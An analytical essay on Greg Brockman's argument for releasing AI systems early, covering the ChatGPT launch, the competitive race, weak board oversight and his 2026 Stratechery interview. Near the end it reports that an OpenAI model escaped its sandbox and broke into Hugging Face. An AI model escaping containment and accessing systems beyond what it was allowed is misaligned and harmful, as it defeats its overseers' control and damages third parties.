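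Albergotti doubted that the bias mattered much yet. ChatGPT was wrong so often that he compared its political answers to those of a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. Each answer also reached only one person. He thought bias would be a more serious worry if chatbots became accurate enough for people to trust them as they trusted Google or Wikipedia.

Brockman said less about false answers. He told Axios that developers needed to make sure people "don't overly rely on outputs" when the stakes were high, and described this as partly a user interface design problem. The published excerpts contain nothing from him on cheating or malicious code. When Stratechery asked him in 2026 about keeping the servers running after the launch, he did not mention misuse.

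## Does the launch support Brockman's case for learning from real-world use?

Brockman believes that a company makes AI safer by releasing weak systems early and learning from what people do with them. He defended this view in a TED talk in April 2023 and in the conversation that followed. The full transcript appears in CSDN's *跟TED演讲学英文*, a Chinese blog post for learners of English.

### The argument, step by step

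Brockman starts from the claim that nobody can foresee everything people will do with an AI system. He said OpenAI had forecast how well a model would solve coding problems by studying models at least 1,000 times smaller. But the effects of releasing a system are harder to predict. OpenAI had mainly feared that people would use GPT-3 to spread misinformation and try to tip elections, but Brockman said the main thing they generated was Viagra spam.

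He then considered the alternative, in which a company builds something very powerful in secret, works out how to make it safe, releases it and hopes it got everything right. Brockman said he did not know how to do this and had always found the idea "terrifying". A month earlier he had described it to Axios as developing technology "without any contact with reality". The company would be relying entirely on its own untested guesses, and would discover its mistakes only when the system was powerful enough for them to do serious damage.

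Brockman wants companies to release systems while they are still imperfect and fairly weak, correct them, and only then move on to stronger ones. This also gives the public time to understand the technology and decide what it wants, which he called "one of the reasons we released ChatGPT".

Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Brockman whether he would open a box that probably held wonderful gifts but had a 1% chance of unleashing unimaginable evils. "Absolutely not," Brockman replied. He would rather such a box were 500 years away than five, but he doesn't think anyone can choose, because computers and algorithms keep improving whether or not OpenAI uses them. If nobody combines these advances, they build up into what he called an "overhang". Whoever eventually combines them will suddenly have a very powerful system, and nobody will have had time to adjust.

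Brockman's case depends heavily on this claim about the overhang, since without it the sensible response to a dangerous technology would be to wait. The claim fits ChatGPT fairly well. By November 2022 developers were already using GPT-3.5 and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, but most people had never talked to a language model. Starting with GPT-4 would have been a bigger shock. Still, people had only 15 weeks to get used to ChatGPT before OpenAI released GPT-4.

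Brockman wanted smaller steps after that. In an April 2023 post, which the video *GPT 5 Will be Released 'Incrementally'* quotes in part, he suggested releasing successive checkpoints (snapshots of a model taken during training). He called this a safety opportunity and said it would be very unlike OpenAI's "historical approach of infrequent major model upgrades". By that standard, the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was too big.

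### How much the launch taught OpenAI

The best evidence for Brockman's case is OpenAI's work on GPT-4. In its announcement, which Willison (2023) quotes, the company said it had spent six months adjusting the model "using lessons from our adversarial testing program as well as ChatGPT". It reported its best results so far on factual accuracy and on refusing forbidden requests.

Learning from ChatGPT's users can explain only part of this, because OpenAI had no ChatGPT users for roughly the first half of that period. Jakub Pachocki, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told Fortune that part of the gain in accuracy seemed to come from using a larger model trained on more data. OpenAI has not separated these effects from those of the lessons it learned from the launch.

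Brockman wrote in his April post that GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on all of OpenAI's safety metrics. The maker of the video wondered whether a smarter model can ever be safer, and cited a new paper in which GPT-4 used tools to devise chemical compounds. The same skill might help someone find a cancer drug or a chemical weapon. A model can refuse more harmful requests than its predecessor and still do more damage when it complies.

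Holding GPT-4 back fits Brockman's policy, because the public was using the weaker model while OpenAI worked on the stronger one. He defended such a gap in an April 2023 interview with Brustein, *AI is moving fast enough to break things*, saying that it gave OpenAI "some breathing room to focus on safety". He thought older and less powerful tools did not need such strong controls. But much of the work on GPT-4 in those months was private testing, so the delay supports combining public release with private testing more than it supports public release alone.

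OpenAI could also learn from real use without releasing a model to everyone. Brockman told the TED audience that when OpenAI first showed GPT-4 to Khan Academy, an online education nonprofit, the model went along with students' bad maths. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, spent 20 hours giving feedback alongside OpenAI's staff, and over a couple of months they taught the model to push back. Working with a willing partner exposed a serious fault and gave OpenAI time to correct it. But Khan would have been less likely to discover that millions of people cared about the chatbot's politics, which surprised OpenAI after the launch. Public release seems most useful for learning what matters to people the company would not have thought to ask.

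Learning from real-world use depends on people noticing when the model fails, which Brockman acknowledged can be difficult. Anyone can correct a wrong sum, but to judge a summary of a book you have to read the book. He compared the problem to asking a child to tidy a room and inspecting only the floor, which may teach the child to stuff the toys in the closet. He proposed having AI help with the checking. On stage, GPT-4 searched the web and corrected its own answer about the time between two blog posts, from two months to two months and one week. Many of ChatGPT's early mistakes were about as easy to check, so OpenAI's success in correcting them is limited evidence that the method will work for systems whose mistakes people cannot see.

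### Did ChatGPT start a race?

Anderson pressed Brockman hardest on competition. He said he had understood that OpenAI's founders meant it to be a check on the big companies, able to slow the field down if necessary, but ChatGPT had instead sent Google and Meta rushing to catch up. Some of their criticism, he said, was that OpenAI was forcing them to release systems "without proper guardrails" or die.

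There was some evidence of such haste. Brustein wrote that Google had "rushed out" its own chatbot, Bard, and that some Microsoft products built on OpenAI's technology had done disturbing things, such as professing love for users. On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause in the most advanced AI research. The letter described "an out-of-control race" between laboratories. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice-president, told Brustein that there had not been "giant companies competing with one another" when the institute held a hopeful conference on AI in 2015.

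OpenAI's founders had foreseen this danger. Shivon Zilis, an early adviser who sat on the nonprofit's board from 2020 to 2023, testified in May 2026 that they had often discussed how to avoid starting an arms race. She said Altman, Brockman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, all believed it was important not to "ignite" one in the early phase (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*). In February 2023, Altman also listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of releasing AI, and said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted (quoted in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*).

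Brockman was more hopeful. He told Axios that "a race to the top on safety is wonderful" and that this was likely to be the net effect, though he accepted that races can have bad side effects. He replied to Anderson that the whole industry was moving in this direction and that building in secret would be worse.

Brockman was right that the race did not begin with ChatGPT. Some of OpenAI's executives had hurried the launch because they feared that another company would release a chatbot first. But if that fear helped set the date, safety was not the only consideration. Even if chatbots were coming anyway, launching a few months later might have let Google and others test theirs more thoroughly.

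A race to the top also requires companies to accept comparisons of their safety work. In October 2023 Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University and a director of OpenAI, co-published a paper that was more favourable to the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival, than to OpenAI's. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). According to Local News Matters, she later testified that Altman had told her he was worried about the paper's content while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. Her account is one side of a bitter quarrel, but it gives little support to the idea that OpenAI welcomed competition on safety.

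The race is also a harder problem for Brockman's argument than bad answers are, because OpenAI cannot correct it by retraining a model. Even if OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT, competitors would still have known how many people wanted a chatbot. Solving the problem would require companies to agree or governments to act. Brockman did call for international cooperation in May 2023, according to Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward 'superintelligence'* (2023), but by then the competition was well under way.

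### Who bore the cost of the lessons

ChatGPT's users had at least chosen to try it, and OpenAI had warned them of its faults. But teachers had no choice when their students started using it in the middle of a school year, and schools had to decide what to do about essays that the chatbot might have written.

Brockman could reasonably reply that schools had to adapt to such systems eventually, and that it was easier to start with a chatbot that made obvious mistakes than with a much better one. Users also benefited. Brockman told the TED audience about a man whose dog was very sick. A vet had advised waiting, and the man gave the dog's blood test to GPT-4, which suggested possible causes and told him to see a professional. A second vet used the information to save the dog. The story shows how the technology can help, but not how often people act on bad advice from it, and Brockman warned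 against relying on it too much.

The people who had to deal with the problems ChatGPT caused had little control over them. Brockman told the audience that getting AI right would "require participation from everyone", including in setting the rules. In practice, a user could press the thumbs-down button on a bad answer, but OpenAI decided what to do with that feedback and when to release the next model. In an interview in *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023), the journalist Karen Hao said that almost everyone affected by AI had "zero say, zero participation".

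Brustein pointed out that makers of potentially dangerous products in other industries must first satisfy public agencies that the products are safe. On 30 March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to halt OpenAI's work on GPT-4. Outside review would have been compatible with gradual release, since a regulator could have approved a weak model for public use and asked for more evidence about a stronger one.

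The public also has to trust the company to act on what it learns. Jan Leike, who had helped OpenAI deal with ChatGPT's early failures, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Brockman replied for himself and Altman in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, writing that the company had raised awareness of AI's risks and opportunities "so that the world can better prepare". ChatGPT did raise public awareness, but that does not answer Leike's complaint about the company's priorities.

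### Who knew about the launch

Oversight inside OpenAI was weak as well. According to the Atlantic passage that Willison quotes, some safety staff had not noticed the launch, and the phrase "low-key research preview" became a joke that employees put on laptop stickers.

Some directors did not know either. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said on a podcast in May 2024, as Hetzner reported. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. Two years later she repeated the claim in a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge that Toner had found out from screenshots. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". But finding out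 this way led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

Zilis testified on the same day, 6 May, that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Local News Matters connected Toner's complaint with "ChatGPT-4", probably by mistake, since the other reports of her testimony refer to ChatGPT and her 2024 comments were about the original launch.

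Altman, who approved the launch, and Brockman, who hosted drinks for the team the night before, were both directors, so "the board" cannot mean every director. The people left out were outside directors, who did not work at OpenAI. Toner was one of those left out, by her own account, and Zilis's testimony suggests that she was another. Toner's "we" probably includes more of them, but the reports of the trial do not list names.

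Both women have reasons to be hostile. Toner voted to dismiss Altman. Zilis has four children with Musk, works for his company Neuralink and was once a party to the lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers spent much of her cross-examination looking for contradictions with her earlier deposition. But the main point is very likely true, because the two accounts agree on it and Toner had made hers public long before the trial.

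OpenAI has a fair excuse for not telling the board about ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 was already available to developers, the company expected ChatGPT to attract a modest number of users, and few boards ask to hear about every minor product. Toner's remark that she was used to not being told also suggests that nobody set out to hide ChatGPT in particular, although it makes the board's oversight in general look worse.

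The excuse fits poorly with Brockman's own argument, however. If a company cannot predict what will happen when it releases a system, its low expectations are a poor reason for not telling the people who oversee it. Toner agrees with him about the uncertainty, and testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". But she thought the company needed independent oversight, and in 2024 she and another former director, Tasha McCauley, wrote that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

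OpenAI also improved its chatbot faster than its safety procedures. It had set up a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft to review risky models before release. According to Local News Matters, Toner testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval, and that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without its review. Altman told the directors that GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review. Toner acknowledged that the safety board's procedures had become "less slapdash" over time.

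She blamed Altman for the board not knowing about the launch, and the reports of her testimony don't mention Brockman on this point. But Brockman knew about the launch and was also a director, so he could have told the others. In September 2026 he discussed ChatGPT and the later board crisis with Stratechery, but the interviewer did not ask him about this.

### Brockman's position in 2026

Stratechery asked Brockman whether ChatGPT's unexpected success had led to the crisis of November 2023. "I don't think that there's a direct causal link," he said, "at least not in my view." He blamed interpersonal tensions that the company had not dealt with early enough, but said everyone at OpenAI felt the stakes rising as the technology progressed.

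Hao had given ChatGPT a larger role. She and a colleague interviewed ten current and former employees for The Atlantic, and she told Hendrix that the chatbot had brought OpenAI's internal conflict to "a tipping point". Employees who wanted to sell products took ChatGPT's popularity as proof of demand, while those who feared that AI might threaten humanity saw people abusing the chatbot and wanted to slow down. But Hao said nobody outside the board knew why it had dismissed Altman. Her reporting is good evidence that ChatGPT divided the company but much weaker evidence that it caused the dismissal.

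Toner's explanation is partly consistent with Brockman's. She denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors and said they had stopped trusting Altman. But one of her examples of why they could not trust him was the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the release was among their grievances even if ChatGPT's success did not cause the crisis.

Brockman still favours wide access, even to models that are good at breaking into computers. He told Stratechery that the instinct to "restrict access massively" had delayed defenders. Attackers will eventually get similar models, so he wants defenders to use the months before then to find and fix their weaknesses. OpenAI had assigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems, and had used its new model, Astra, to search those systems for flaws. His approach is more cautious than the launch of ChatGPT, which was open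 to anyone from the first day, because it would give defenders access before attackers. He also conceded that defenders would have made much less progress with the weaker models of a few months earlier, so the delay may not have hurt them much.

The interviewer was sceptical, because an OpenAI model had recently escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He asked why OpenAI had not used its own models to test the sandbox. Brockman answered that the company had since changed its culture and raised its standards. The incident exposes a gap in the case he made in 2023, because OpenAI was running the model itself, and a policy on public releases does not prevent accidents inside the laboratory.

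Brockman now describes safety, security, capability and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) as "all requirements" that must advance together. He said that safety, security and alignment were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development", and that OpenAI had standards for all four. He did not say how far capability would have to get ahead of the other three before the company stopped.
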